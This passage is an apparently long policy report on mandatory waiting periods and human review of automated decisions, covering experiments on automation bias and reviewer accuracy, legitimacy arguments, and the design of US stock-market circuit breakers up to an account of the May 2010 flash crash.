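# Mandatory human pauses in automated legal, military and economic decisions

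## What a mandatory pause is and what it is meant to protect

A mandatory pause is a rule that stops an automated decision from taking effect until a set time has passed, a person has acted, or both. Stock exchanges, banks, insurers, employers, welfare agencies and armed forces all work under such rules or face proposals for them. Software can now make judgments in a fraction of a second that would take an official hours, and lawmakers who distrust those judgments often respond by requiring a delay or human involvement before they take effect. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that over forty government policies in the United States require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or human involvement in them. Often the software only recommends and a person formally decides (a decision-support system). A pause matters there too, because a person who signs within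 seconds may contribute little to the decision.

### The forms a pause can take

Under a fixed waiting time, the decision takes effect automatically when the time is up, whether or not anybody has looked at it. In *Decision Time*, the philosopher Daniel Susser (2022) gives an example from outside computing, waiting periods before an abortion, which he takes from the political theorist Elizabeth Cohen. Another example is a trading halt, which stops trading in a security or a whole market for a fixed time after a large price move. This report uses the term "minimum decision window" when the rule is defined by its length, such as five seconds or 72 hours.

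A required approval has the opposite default, so nothing happens until a person says yes. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, though Crootof and colleagues use the phrase more loosely, for anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision. They suggest that a regulator could slow high-frequency trading by making a person approve each trade.

A hold applies to an action that a customer or official has already started. Banks use software that evaluates payments instantly and stops suspicious ones; under a hold, the payment stays stopped until a person releases it. Finally, a rule can let the machine make a decision but delay its effect until after a review. Facebook did this for some users, the *Wall Street Journal* revealed in 2021. When the company's systems concluded that a politician or celebrity might have broken the rules, the post stayed up while better-trained staff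 reviewed it. Ordinary users' posts went through a faster process, which removed a good deal of material that Facebook's rules allowed.

These defaults matter most when an office is overloaded. A fixed wait then lets every decision through unread, while a required approval creates a backlog, and managers start asking why the reviewers are so slow. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself and can step in to stop it. This arrangement involves no pause, because the system doesn't wait for the human.

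### Who uses the time

Usually an operator, such as a clerk, analyst or officer, uses the pause to check the machine's recommendation. To give more than nominal approval, the operator needs enough time, the case file, some idea of how the software tends to go wrong, and the authority to refuse. In other schemes, the affected person uses the pause to object before the harm occurs. That person needs notice of the decision, the reasons for it, and access to someone who can change the outcome. The public and its representatives can also use a pause to deliberate, though they need weeks or months and will mostly be debating the system rather than a single case.

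A procedure can formally provide time for one of these people without giving anyone time in practice. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a fraud-detection system called MIDAS, which flagged claimants and sent them automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes that nobody monitored. If no reply came, the system charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Claimants had a period in which to object, but many presumably never knew it had started. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit put the error rate at 93 percent. When a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the fraud allegations were wrong. The two figures do not come from an experiment, and the cases that reached staff may have differed from the rest, but 44 percent is still a bad error rate for a reviewed process. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud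 determination. That remedy relies on the operator and, on its own, does not help a claimant who never sees the questionnaire.

In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) propose "democracy-in-the-loop" for public deliberation. In 2024 they held four workshops, in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin, where participants deliberated using a purpose-built AI platform. The organisers added "meaningful frictions", disruptions that slow the exchange, expose assumptions and invite criticism. Four workshops cannot show that the method would suit a tax authority, but they illustrate a use of time quite different from a clerk's check, because participants could question the terms on which the system worked as well as its outputs.

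### Legitimacy, real and perceived

A mandatory pause might help catch errors. It might also protect democratic legitimacy, meaning that citizens have reason to accept a decision because someone with proper authority backs it, they can contest it, and someone is accountable for it.

Political scientists often divide legitimacy by its source. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from citizens authorising those who govern, from output legitimacy, which comes from government solving their problems. Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedure between the two, including its openness and accountability. A pause mainly serves throughput. It adds nothing to authorisation unless legislators use the time, and it improves results only if somebody catches mistakes. Van Kersbergen, in *SLOMODEMO proposal*, criticises research on time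 in democratic politics for concentrating almost entirely on input and throughput and neglecting performance. It would be easy to neglect performance when judging pauses too, but a benefits office with a flawless review procedure still has a legitimacy problem if it pays people months late.

Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, break the idea down differently, into four requirements that they think stand or fall together:

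- Accountability: a human agent or institution bears responsibility and can face sanction or removal.
- Traceable authority: an unbroken chain of authorisation runs from the decision to the people it represents.
- Consent: those people have a practical ability to understand and shape the arrangements.
- Revisability: they can contest decisions and get errors corrected.

A pause before a decision takes effect most directly protects the ability to revise it, since an objection is much less useful after a bailiff has enforced the decision. A pause also helps with accountability if the reviewer actually makes the decision. It seems unlikely to restore a broken chain of authority.

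Perceived legitimacy is how far people say, in surveys and experiments, that they accept a decision or procedure as rightful. Crootof and colleagues cite work by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, who found that perceived legitimacy fell as AI involvement in a decision rose, although the origin of the data (gathered for that decision or aggregated by a third party) had far more influence than the type of decision-maker. Crootof and colleagues infer that a person in the loop could make a decision look more legitimate whether or not the reasons that person gives are accurate. If so, a pause can raise acceptance without improving accountability or the chance to object, and a survey showing public approval is weak evidence that the pause works.

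### What speed changes

Why should it matter that a decision comes quickly, if it is the right one? Susser answers by separating four dimensions of algorithmic speed.

Duration is the time it takes to reach a judgment. His example is a post that reads as a death threat until later messages reveal that the recipient had just lured the sender to a surprise party. The information needed to judge the post did not exist when it was posted, so no computer, however good, could have used it. This seems to me the best argument for waiting that does not depend on humans being wiser than machines.

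Timing is whether a judgment comes before or after the act. Fast software lets an institution block conduct that it could once only punish. Susser, following the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, worries that enforcement nobody can escape locks in the errors of badly drafted rules and removes a practical check on government. Frequency is how often the judgments come. Credit scores once changed roughly monthly and now change constantly, which gives a borrower less opportunity to make up for a lapse. Lived time is how all this feels to the person being judged, who needs time to understand a decision before accepting or resisting it.

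A pause affects the duration and timing of decisions much more than their frequency. A lender who must wait a day before cutting someone's credit can still rescore that person every hour.

Susser also warns that deciding quickly may save less than it appears to. Social media companies automated moderation, made many errors, and then had to build slow appeal procedures when users demanded them, so careful judgment came after the decisions instead of before. Virginia Eubanks recounts that Indiana's contract for automated welfare enrolment made call-centre response time a key measure of performance, but not the accuracy of decisions.

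The political theorist William Scheuerman argues in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), on Susser's summary, that the quickening of social and economic life shifts power towards the executive. In this account, legislatures in liberal constitutions are expected to be slow and deliberative because they write lasting laws that people can plan around, while the executive is associated with "dispatch". As life accelerates, politics turns from planning the future to managing the present, and the executive looks better suited to that work. Susser's own example of legislative haste is the authorisation of military force that Congress passed days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that presidents were still relying on almost two decades later. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* adds that parliaments and courts lose ground precisely because they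 slow decisions down. Scheuerman's *Time and the Separation of Powers* (2024) examines the assumptions about time behind the division of government into branches.

Scheuerman's thesis is plausible but hard to test. Van Kersbergen finds theories of social acceleration rich but lacking in causal and empirical precision, and quick communications can also help a parliament consult and deliberate. If Scheuerman is right, most mandatory pauses don't address the problem he describes. An official who spends six minutes on a file slows the executive a little but returns nothing to the legislature. Engin and colleagues see a related gap, since a parliament that examines algorithmic oversight once a session is reviewing a historical record.

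### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who put a human in the loop rarely state the purpose. They list nine possible roles:

| Role | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixes factual errors, poor fit to an unusual case, or bias |
| Resilience | Takes over or shuts the system down when it fails |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision |
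| Dignitary | Spares the affected person treatment as a mere object |
| Accountability | Bears legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Serves as proof that regulators did something |
| Friction | Slows the process, or slows the adoption of the system |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job in existence |
| Interface | Links the software to the people who use it |

One person may fill several of these roles at once and succeed in one while failing in another. A clerk who spends ten minutes on each file and approves every one adds friction but corrects nothing. Crootof and colleagues think it is fair to hold the person accountable if he or she has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Otherwise the person becomes a "liability sponge", taking blame that belongs to those who designed or bought the system.

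The most common mistake, in their view, is the "MABA-MABA trap". The initials stand for "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and the idea goes back to a list that Paul Fitts drew up in 1951 for air traffic control. Machines are faster and more consistent than people but less able to handle unusual cases. Legislators who fall into the trap add a person to a machine and expect the strengths of both, but the combination is a new system with its own faults. People may have to stay vigilant through long stretches in which nothing happens, which they do badly, and their skills fade as the machine takes over the work that kept them in practice.

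The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain*, which killed ten sailors, shows how more human control can make a ship less safe. The ship's new navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain ran it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed several safeguards and let helmsmen transfer steering between stations without realising it. A display showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the system.

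### A rough calculation

For the corrective role, at least, one can do some arithmetic. What follows is an illustrative model with invented figures, not an estimate of any real scheme:

Net value per case = e·d·H − (1−e)·f·L − C

Here e is the share of the machine's recommendations that are wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, and H is the harm avoided by catching it. f is the chance that the reviewer overturns a correct recommendation, and L is the resulting loss. C is the total loss from the wait, including staff time and any loss or harm to the people waiting.

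Suppose the automated screen is wrong in 2 percent of cases (e), the reviewer catches 50 percent of those errors (d), and each catch saves £10,000 (H). Suppose also that the reviewer wrongly overturns 1 percent of correct decisions (f) at a cost of £1,000 each (L), and that waiting costs £20 a case (C). On average, the pause then saves £100 a case through caught errors and loses £9.80 through wrongly overturned decisions, for a net gain of £70.20 after the cost of waiting. If d fell to 5 percent, as it might with a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the screen, caught errors would save only £10 a case and the pause would lose £19.80. With the other figures unchanged, the pause breaks even when the reviewer catches about 15 percent of the errors.

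The machine makes 200 mistakes in the 10,000 cases it handles each day. Attentive reviewers catch 100 of them, while inattentive reviewers catch 10 and overturn 98 correct decisions. Whether extra time helps reviewers catch more mistakes has to be tested. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, is a reason not to assume that it does.

Staffing costs, however, favor shorter reviews. At six minutes each, 10,000 cases take 1,000 hours to review, or 125 reviewers working eight hours a day without a break. At thirty seconds each, eleven reviewers would be enough. An agency short of money can therefore comply with a rule that requires only human approval at less than a tenth of the staff cost, and its approval records could look the same.

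The model uses average harms and leaves out any care that designers take because they expect a check, the value of dignity, and the value of having someone to answer for the outcome. If the machine improves until only 0.5 percent of its recommendations are wrong, even the attentive reviewer's pause loses £4.95 a case. On accuracy alone, human review therefore stops being worthwhile once the software is good enough.

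### Decisions that must stay with people, and people who cannot wait

Engin and colleagues reject that conclusion for a class of decisions they call the "non-delegable core". It covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a human must be present in the act of making these decisions, however accurate the machine is. A system cannot bear responsibility, they say, so a chain of authority that ends in a system does not lead to anyone who can. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues do not rely on such deficiencies, since engineers might one day fix them.

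They respond to three objections. The first is that people already made the decisions by writing the rules. They reply that these are the cases that rules written in advance don't cover. The second is that another AI could review the first one's decisions. They reply that this adds a step to the process but still doesn't put a person at the end of it. The third and hardest is that good software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and contest. They concede this, but reply that it improves what the system does without settling who is responsible for it.

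That reply does not fully explain why an agency head could not answer for software as a minister answers for civil servants. In the older arrangement that Engin and colleagues describe, a minister was responsible for every decision made under his or her authority, including a great many that no minister could have seen. Engin and colleagues can say that a responsible human was present at every step, but a reader who cares chiefly about wrongful detentions may still prefer the process that produces fewer of them. Their argument also supports requiring a human decision rather than a delay as such. It extends to cumulative effects as well, which no case-by-case pause can address. Millions of minor content-moderation decisions may together narrow what a public can discuss, and only somebody monitoring the whole pattern would see it.

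Slowness can itself deny justice. Susser points to the American constitutional right to a speedy trial, which limits the time for a decision even if that means leaving out relevant evidence, partly because the defendant may be in jail while waiting. Legislation is supposed to be slow and trials quick, so a rule that suits one may be wrong for the other. Social Europe defends slow democracy but says that a slow response to a pandemic would amount to a crime.

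The harm from waiting depends on what the machine was about to do. Suppose the agency with 10,000 cases a day hires 25 reviewers instead of 125 and keeps the six-minute rule. They clear 2,000 cases a day, so after one working week the backlog is 40,000 cases, which would take them twenty working days to clear. Someone facing a deduction from wages keeps their full pay for another month, while someone with no income waits a month for a first payment. A legislature can avoid some of this harm by letting the machine grant requests immediately and making only refusals and penalties wait, though in criminal justice, or in a dispute between two private parties, every outcome may harm somebody.

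## Experiments on whether extra time improves human judgment

In the rough calculation above, a pause was worthwhile only if the reviewer caught enough of the machine's errors. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure how many errors people catch and whether extra time helps them catch more. Many of their participants were online workers who did short tasks for a few dollars, with no real job or benefit at stake. The experiments also concern the operator's time, so they are poor evidence of whether an affected person or a legislature would use a delay well.

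A delay before the machine's recommendation appears gives a clerk the chance to form a view of the case first, which a delay after the clerk has opened a file marked "fraud" cannot do. Under a rule that only requires a person to approve the machine's output, the reviewer will often see the recommendation first.

### Delay before the recommendation

Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, slowed an algorithm's replies and found that people then judged its accuracy better. Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), describes a series of these experiments, some online and some in person, using simple visual recognition tasks. With a slower algorithm, people followed good advice more and bad advice "somewhat less". In interviews, participants often said they used the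 wait to think about the task and compare their own estimate with the algorithm's. These results are encouraging, but part of the benefit was greater trust in algorithms that deserved it, and the drop in following bad advice was modest for a safeguard against errors.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a wait and two other ways of making people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where a "cognitive forcing function" is a step, such as a checklist or a diagnostic time-out, that interrupts a snap judgment.

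The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it misidentified the key ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others first saw a message for 30 seconds claiming that the AI was processing the image. In a third design, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in a fourth, they gave their own answer first and could change it afterwards. The researchers pooled the wait, button and answer-first designs as "forcing" designs. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

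| Design | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected. But people who never saw the AI did far better on those questions, so the designs undid less than half of the damage from bad advice.

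Overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. The forcing designs improved accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, which by itself should have raised the total by nearly five points. The smaller rise implies that people in these designs did about five points worse when the AI was right, though this estimate is approximate because the published averages are rounded and adjusted. The result fits the earlier model, in which a reviewer who rejects more bad recommendations may also reject more good ones.

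The experiment can't show whether the 30-second wait had any effect by itself. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but each was tested on only a fraction of the participants, so their effects may still differ. Participants who waited also had a picture to study and a question they could answer without help, while a benefits clerk waiting for a risk score with no case file has neither.

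Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced overreliance on the AI, so an agency that lets its staff choose their favorite review screen may well end up with the one that catches the fewest mistakes. The benefit of these designs also varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers (both ingredient and substitute) from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy it. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved substantially on the easier task of spotting the ingredient.

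### Delay with the recommendation already in view

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) put people in a situation closer to that of a reviewing clerk. It studied anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a number or answer someone else has supplied. The 47 participants predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using details such as past failures and absences, with an AI prediction on the screen from the start.

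The researchers encouraged trust by telling people that the AI was 85 percent accurate. In the test, only 58 percent of its predictions were right, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions in cases where a participant who had learned the task had a fair chance of spotting the error. Each person worked through blocks of cases in random order, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, and could not move on early.

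Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent of the time when they had 25 seconds. This is the most direct evidence that time alone can help people reject a wrong recommendation, but it is based on only 94 decisions at each time setting (two per person). The 95 percent confidence interval for the trend runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second, so 15 more seconds might raise the disagreement rate by anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points.

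Extra time helped people use knowledge they already had. In the other cases, where participants probably knew no more than the AI did, they disagreed with it about 10 percent of the time however long they had.

A pilot had suggested that people needed at least 10 seconds for this task and that 25 were enough, so the experiment compared rushed people with unrushed ones. That makes it weak evidence for adding a sixth minute to a five-minute review. It also didn't test times as short as the five-second minimum proposed for autonomous weapons, which draws on studies of drivers retaking control and soldiers identifying targets.

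For a decision with two possible answers, the trade-off between catching errors and spoiling good decisions can be written with the symbols of the earlier model:

Accuracy = (1−e)(1−f) + e·d

As before, e is the machine's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overturns. Suppose extra time raises d by 19 points, as in the experiment. If missed errors and wrongly overturned decisions are equally harmful, a 2.1-point rise in f cancels the benefit when e is 10 percent, and a 0.4-point rise cancels it when e is 2 percent. If a missed error does ten times as much harm, as assumed earlier, f could rise by 3.9 points in the 2 percent case before the benefit disappeared, not counting any drawbacks of the extra time itself.

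Rastogi and colleagues concluded that reviewers should spend more time on cases where the machine reports low confidence and less on the rest. They proved that this policy is best if more time never reduces accuracy on low-confidence cases and never improves it on high-confidence ones. On that assumption, a uniform minimum decision window wastes time on high-confidence cases. Because the machine can report high confidence and still be wrong, the researchers advise keeping some human review even of those cases.

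Their second experiment, with 479 participants, tested the policy of allowing 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 seconds for high-confidence ones. The researchers showed participants three useful facts about each student that they withheld from the AI, so that people had something to contribute. Overall accuracy was between 61 and 62 percent for every group working with the AI, however the researchers allotted the time, and 61.9 percent for people working alone.

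The groups' results differed only on cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Groups that received no explanation of the timing got 36 to 38 percent of those cases right. A group that had the same uneven timing and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high got 43.8 percent. No group saw the confidence label without the uneven timing, so the effect of the label alone is unknown. But people who got 25 seconds on these cases without the label did little better than people who got 18 seconds on every case.

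People who never saw the AI's prediction, and also had 25 seconds per case, got 61.8 percent of these cases right. Those who had the same time and saw the AI's answer without a label got 37.5 percent right. Showing the recommendation first therefore lowered accuracy far more than extra time raised it. The experiment gives agencies more reason to have reviewers decide before seeing the AI's recommendation than to lengthen the pause.

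### What more recent work adds

A newer experiment gives some reason to doubt that people use short waits to think. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 online participants do writing or advice tasks with a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began each answer. They logged participants' behavior, including how often they sent or edited prompts and copied text. The length of the wait made no detectable difference to this behavior. The researchers did not plant errors for participants to find, so this is only indirect evidence about checking, but if longer waits had made people more reflective, their behavior might have changed a little.

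Tan and colleagues also describe earlier work on coloured highlights that marked doubtful claims, omissions and levels of confidence in a text. Unlike a countdown, a highlight directs the reader to a particular place. The highlights slowed readers and encouraged critical reading, but people skimmed when there was too little interruption and found it a burden when there was too much. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) similarly warns in its review of the field that excessive disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

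A half-hour experiment also can't show how reviewers behave after months with the same software. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) reports that in his own research, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. His article is an opinion piece and gives no sample sizes. If the finding holds up, reviewers will catch a larger share of errors in the first week of a new scheme than a year later, and an agency would have to keep inserting known errors into the queue to measure the change.

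### Whether a reviewer improves the result at all

The experiments above compare reviewers given more time with reviewers given less. A legislature deciding whether to require human approval also needs to know how automated decisions reviewed by a person compare with unreviewed ones.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better.

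*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updated this work using AI agents that find new studies, screen them and extract the numbers with little human involvement. The new estimate of the gap is 0.35 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. This interval overlaps a good deal with the earlier one, so the update confirms the direction of the earlier result but doesn't show that human-AI teams have got worse. Readers may also want a person to check the agents' extraction before relying on the estimate to two decimal places.

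People with AI advice can do worse than the better of the two and still do better than they would have alone. In the meal experiment, people with AI help beat people without it across all questions. *Human oversight of AI*, a psychology article in In-Mind, likewise says that where AI exceeds human skill, joint decisions may slightly improve on human decisions while still falling short of the AI's own.

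A mandatory pause should usually be compared with the machine alone, because the rule adds a person to a machine that could otherwise act. On that comparison, the pooled results imply that required approval is most likely to improve accuracy in jobs people still do better than the software, and that it will start to reduce accuracy as the software improves, as the rough calculation suggested. However, the experiments cover many tasks and many ways of dividing the work, so their average can't show how a benefits officer with a full file and a power of veto would perform.

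Some evidence suggests that military professionals do better than online volunteers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) examined automation bias in national security decisions, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) then compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group had a more accurate sense of when to rely on AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper presents this as the first direct experimental evidence on the bias in a military population and attributes much of the difference to training. But people were not randomly assigned to the Academy, so the difference could also reflect who applies and gets in. The paper also cautions that military AI carries risks besides operators trusting it too much, such as those from decisions made higher up the organisation.

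Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI that discriminated or one the researchers had programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either. In the Commission's own account of the study, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

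According to Gaudeul and colleagues, these overseers followed the AI in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. Their refusals therefore didn't depend on bias, the main fault they were legally meant to catch. An auditor who saw the 45 percent refusal rate would probably still conclude that the reviewers were independent and conscientious. Although a high approval rate may be a sign of nominal approval, auditors can't treat a low one as proof of useful review.

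More minutes per file probably wouldn't have fixed this. Discrimination often shows up only as a pattern across many applicants, because each rejection looks defensible on its own. Oversight didn't help in the experiment. Using the fair AI did reduce gender bias in the final decisions, but not bias by nationality. A reviewer with a monthly table of outcomes by group would have been more likely to notice a problem than one with an extra half-minute per application.

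### Why slower can look better

Review might make people more willing to accept a decision even where it adds little accuracy. The evidence on this effect is clearer for human involvement than for delay, where it is mixed.

*Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with a total of 1,928 participants. In a typical study, participants imagined they were sales officers who received a forecast from either a colleague or an algorithm, described as arriving "immediately", for example, or "after a long pause". In the third study, 486 participants rated a colleague's slow forecasts 4.85 out of 7 for accuracy and quick ones 3.34. They rated an algorithm's slow forecasts lower than its quick ones, at 4.69 and 4.91. Speed had a much smaller effect on ratings of algorithms than on ratings of people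 (standardised effects of 0.14 and 0.85).

The researchers attribute the difference to how hard people think forecasting is for humans and for algorithms. Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases. But about four in five thought forecasting was difficult for a human, and about as many thought it was easy for an algorithm, so they gave credit only for the human's effort. When the researchers varied the difficulty in two smaller studies of 100 people each, participants preferred slow predictions on hard tasks, and the penalty for slow algorithms was no longer statistically significant. In a later study of football forecasts, however, the penalty returned and grew as people saw more slow predictions.

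Tan and colleagues got the opposite result with their chatbot. People who waited 2 seconds rated its answers less thoughtful than people who waited 9 or 20 seconds did, although the software was the same at every speed. Many participants took the longer delay for deliberation. Perhaps writing a slogan or advising a friend seems harder for a machine than predicting sales, which would reconcile the two findings. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* points out the risk that people will trust a slower system too much, whether or not its output is better.

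A large field study suggests that people reward work they can see being done. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. For repeated questions, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared on the screen as the model wrote it, or showed a stored answer from the same model all at once.

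The researchers compared 265 texts that had appeared both gradually and all at once. The same text won 57 percent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29 percent when it appeared all at once. Voters called the instant version less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect. But across 324,029 conversations, answers that overloaded servers had slowed won no more votes, and a slow first reply made visitors less likely to ask a second question. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters credited the visible effort or just found gradual text easier to read.

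They connect this to the "labor illusion", which Buell and Norton described in 2011. On simulated travel and dating websites, users valued the service more when they watched a display of the search in progress, but not when the service searched more sites. Choosing between chatbot answers is very different from accepting the loss of a benefit, so one shouldn't apply the numbers to benefit decisions. But an agency could plausibly raise satisfaction by showing a progress bar and a message that the case is under review, whether or not anyone was reviewing it.

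A human name on the decision may have the same effect. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people judged algorithmic assessments less fair and trustworthy than identical human ones, so the preference can't have come from the assessments' quality. This agrees with the survey work by Martin and Waldman mentioned earlier.

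### When approval is no benefit

People who think a decision is fair are more likely to comply with it and less likely to feel humiliated, so their acceptance has some value when that belief is true. But if the human review is only nominal, the belief is false and can leave them worse off than if they had known that a machine decided.

People affected by automated decisions also act as a check on the system, because they can appeal. Suppose an agency's software makes 200 wrong decisions in 10,000, no one reviews them, and 30 percent of the people wronged appeal and win. Appeals then correct 60 errors. Now the agency adds reviewers who spend thirty seconds on each file and catch 5 percent of the errors, or 10. Its letters truthfully state that an official approved each decision. If that assurance reduces successful appeals to 20 percent of the remaining 190 errors, appeals correct 38, and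 the total number of errors corrected falls from 60 to 48. The agency corrects fewer errors despite hiring staff and slowing its decisions, yet the public might well prefer the new arrangement.

These figures are invented. The experiments on perception measured ratings, votes and follow-up questions, not appeals, so the size of any drop in appeals is a guess. In this example, the reviewed system does worse than the unreviewed one if the share of wronged people who appeal and win falls below about 26 percent. If attentive reviewers caught half of the errors, the reviewed system would do better even if nobody appealed.

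Spatola calls nominal review "procedural theater", in which a person is present in the workflow but the check is too cursory to be a safeguard. It also turns the reviewer into the "liability sponge" described earlier. If citizens would lose their reason for accepting a decision once they watched the review, the review adds nothing to democratic legitimacy. Researchers could test for this cheaply in a survey by telling half the respondents how long the reviewer spent on the file and how often reviewers refuse, and then asking everyone whether the decision was fair.

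## Trading halts on stock and futures exchanges

A trading halt pauses automated buying and selling for a few seconds or minutes without requiring anyone to review or approve a trade. The pause is the same for everyone in the market, and trading resumes when it ends, even if nobody has used the time. Halts are therefore a fairly pure example of a minimum decision window, and exchanges have used them long enough that there is some evidence of what people and machines do during the wait.

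### How the American rules work

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, fell by almost 23 percent. Some of the selling came from funds that followed computer models and sold more as prices dropped. tastylive's *Stock market circuit breakers explained* traces market-wide halts, or "circuit breakers", to that crash. A presidential commission under Nicholas Brady recommended them in January 1988. It argued that a halt would give firms time to settle their debts and find out who was still solvent, and would let exchanges publicise a shortage of buyers, which might attract more. It also hoped that traders would use the pause to think.

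The first circuit breakers halted trading when the Dow fell by a set number of points. According to Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*, circuit breakers stopped the American markets only once before 2020, on October 27, 1997. A 350-point fall that day halted trading for half an hour. Within about 25 minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 550 points, which closed the market until the next morning. By then, 550 points was only about 7 percent of the index. Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* describes how the rules later changed to use percentage falls in the broader S&P 500 index and to cover all exchanges.

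Today's rules measure the fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. The table is based on the law firm Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) and the legal magazine IFLR's *PRIMER*.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | After 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13 percent | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20 percent | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

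Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, so if the market falls 7 percent, recovers and falls 7 percent again, trading does not stop the second time. Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange, wrote that the pause gives investors time to absorb information and make decisions accordingly.

A separate system covers individual stocks. In June 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a five-minute halt on all exchanges for any stock whose price had moved 10 percent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The rule began as a pilot for stocks in the S&P 500. A halt began only after someone had already traded at a bad price, so in 2013 the SEC began to phase in a replacement, called limit up-limit down, which blocks such trades before they happen.

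Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $50 over the past five minutes. Its price band is 5 percent, so nobody can trade the shares below $47.50 or above $52.50. If heavy selling pushes the price to $47.50 and it doesn't move back inside the band within 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes, as the SEC's investor page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* explains. An auction then sets a new price. Most smaller companies have a band of 10 percent, very cheap shares have wider ones, and the bands double near the start and end of the day. The 15-second wait gives missing orders a chance to return by themselves, while the five-minute halt is for more fundamental price moves, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

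### The five-second pause of May 6, 2010

These rules for single stocks were a response to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC investigated the crash with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures (contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date). Their joint report is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), and the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints its executive summary.

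At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about European debt, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is an electronically traded future on the S&P 500. The company used an algorithm set to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Every extra 1,000 contracts traded by others therefore raised its target for the next minute by 90. The sale took 20 minutes. The same company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts when it combined manual trading with several algorithms.

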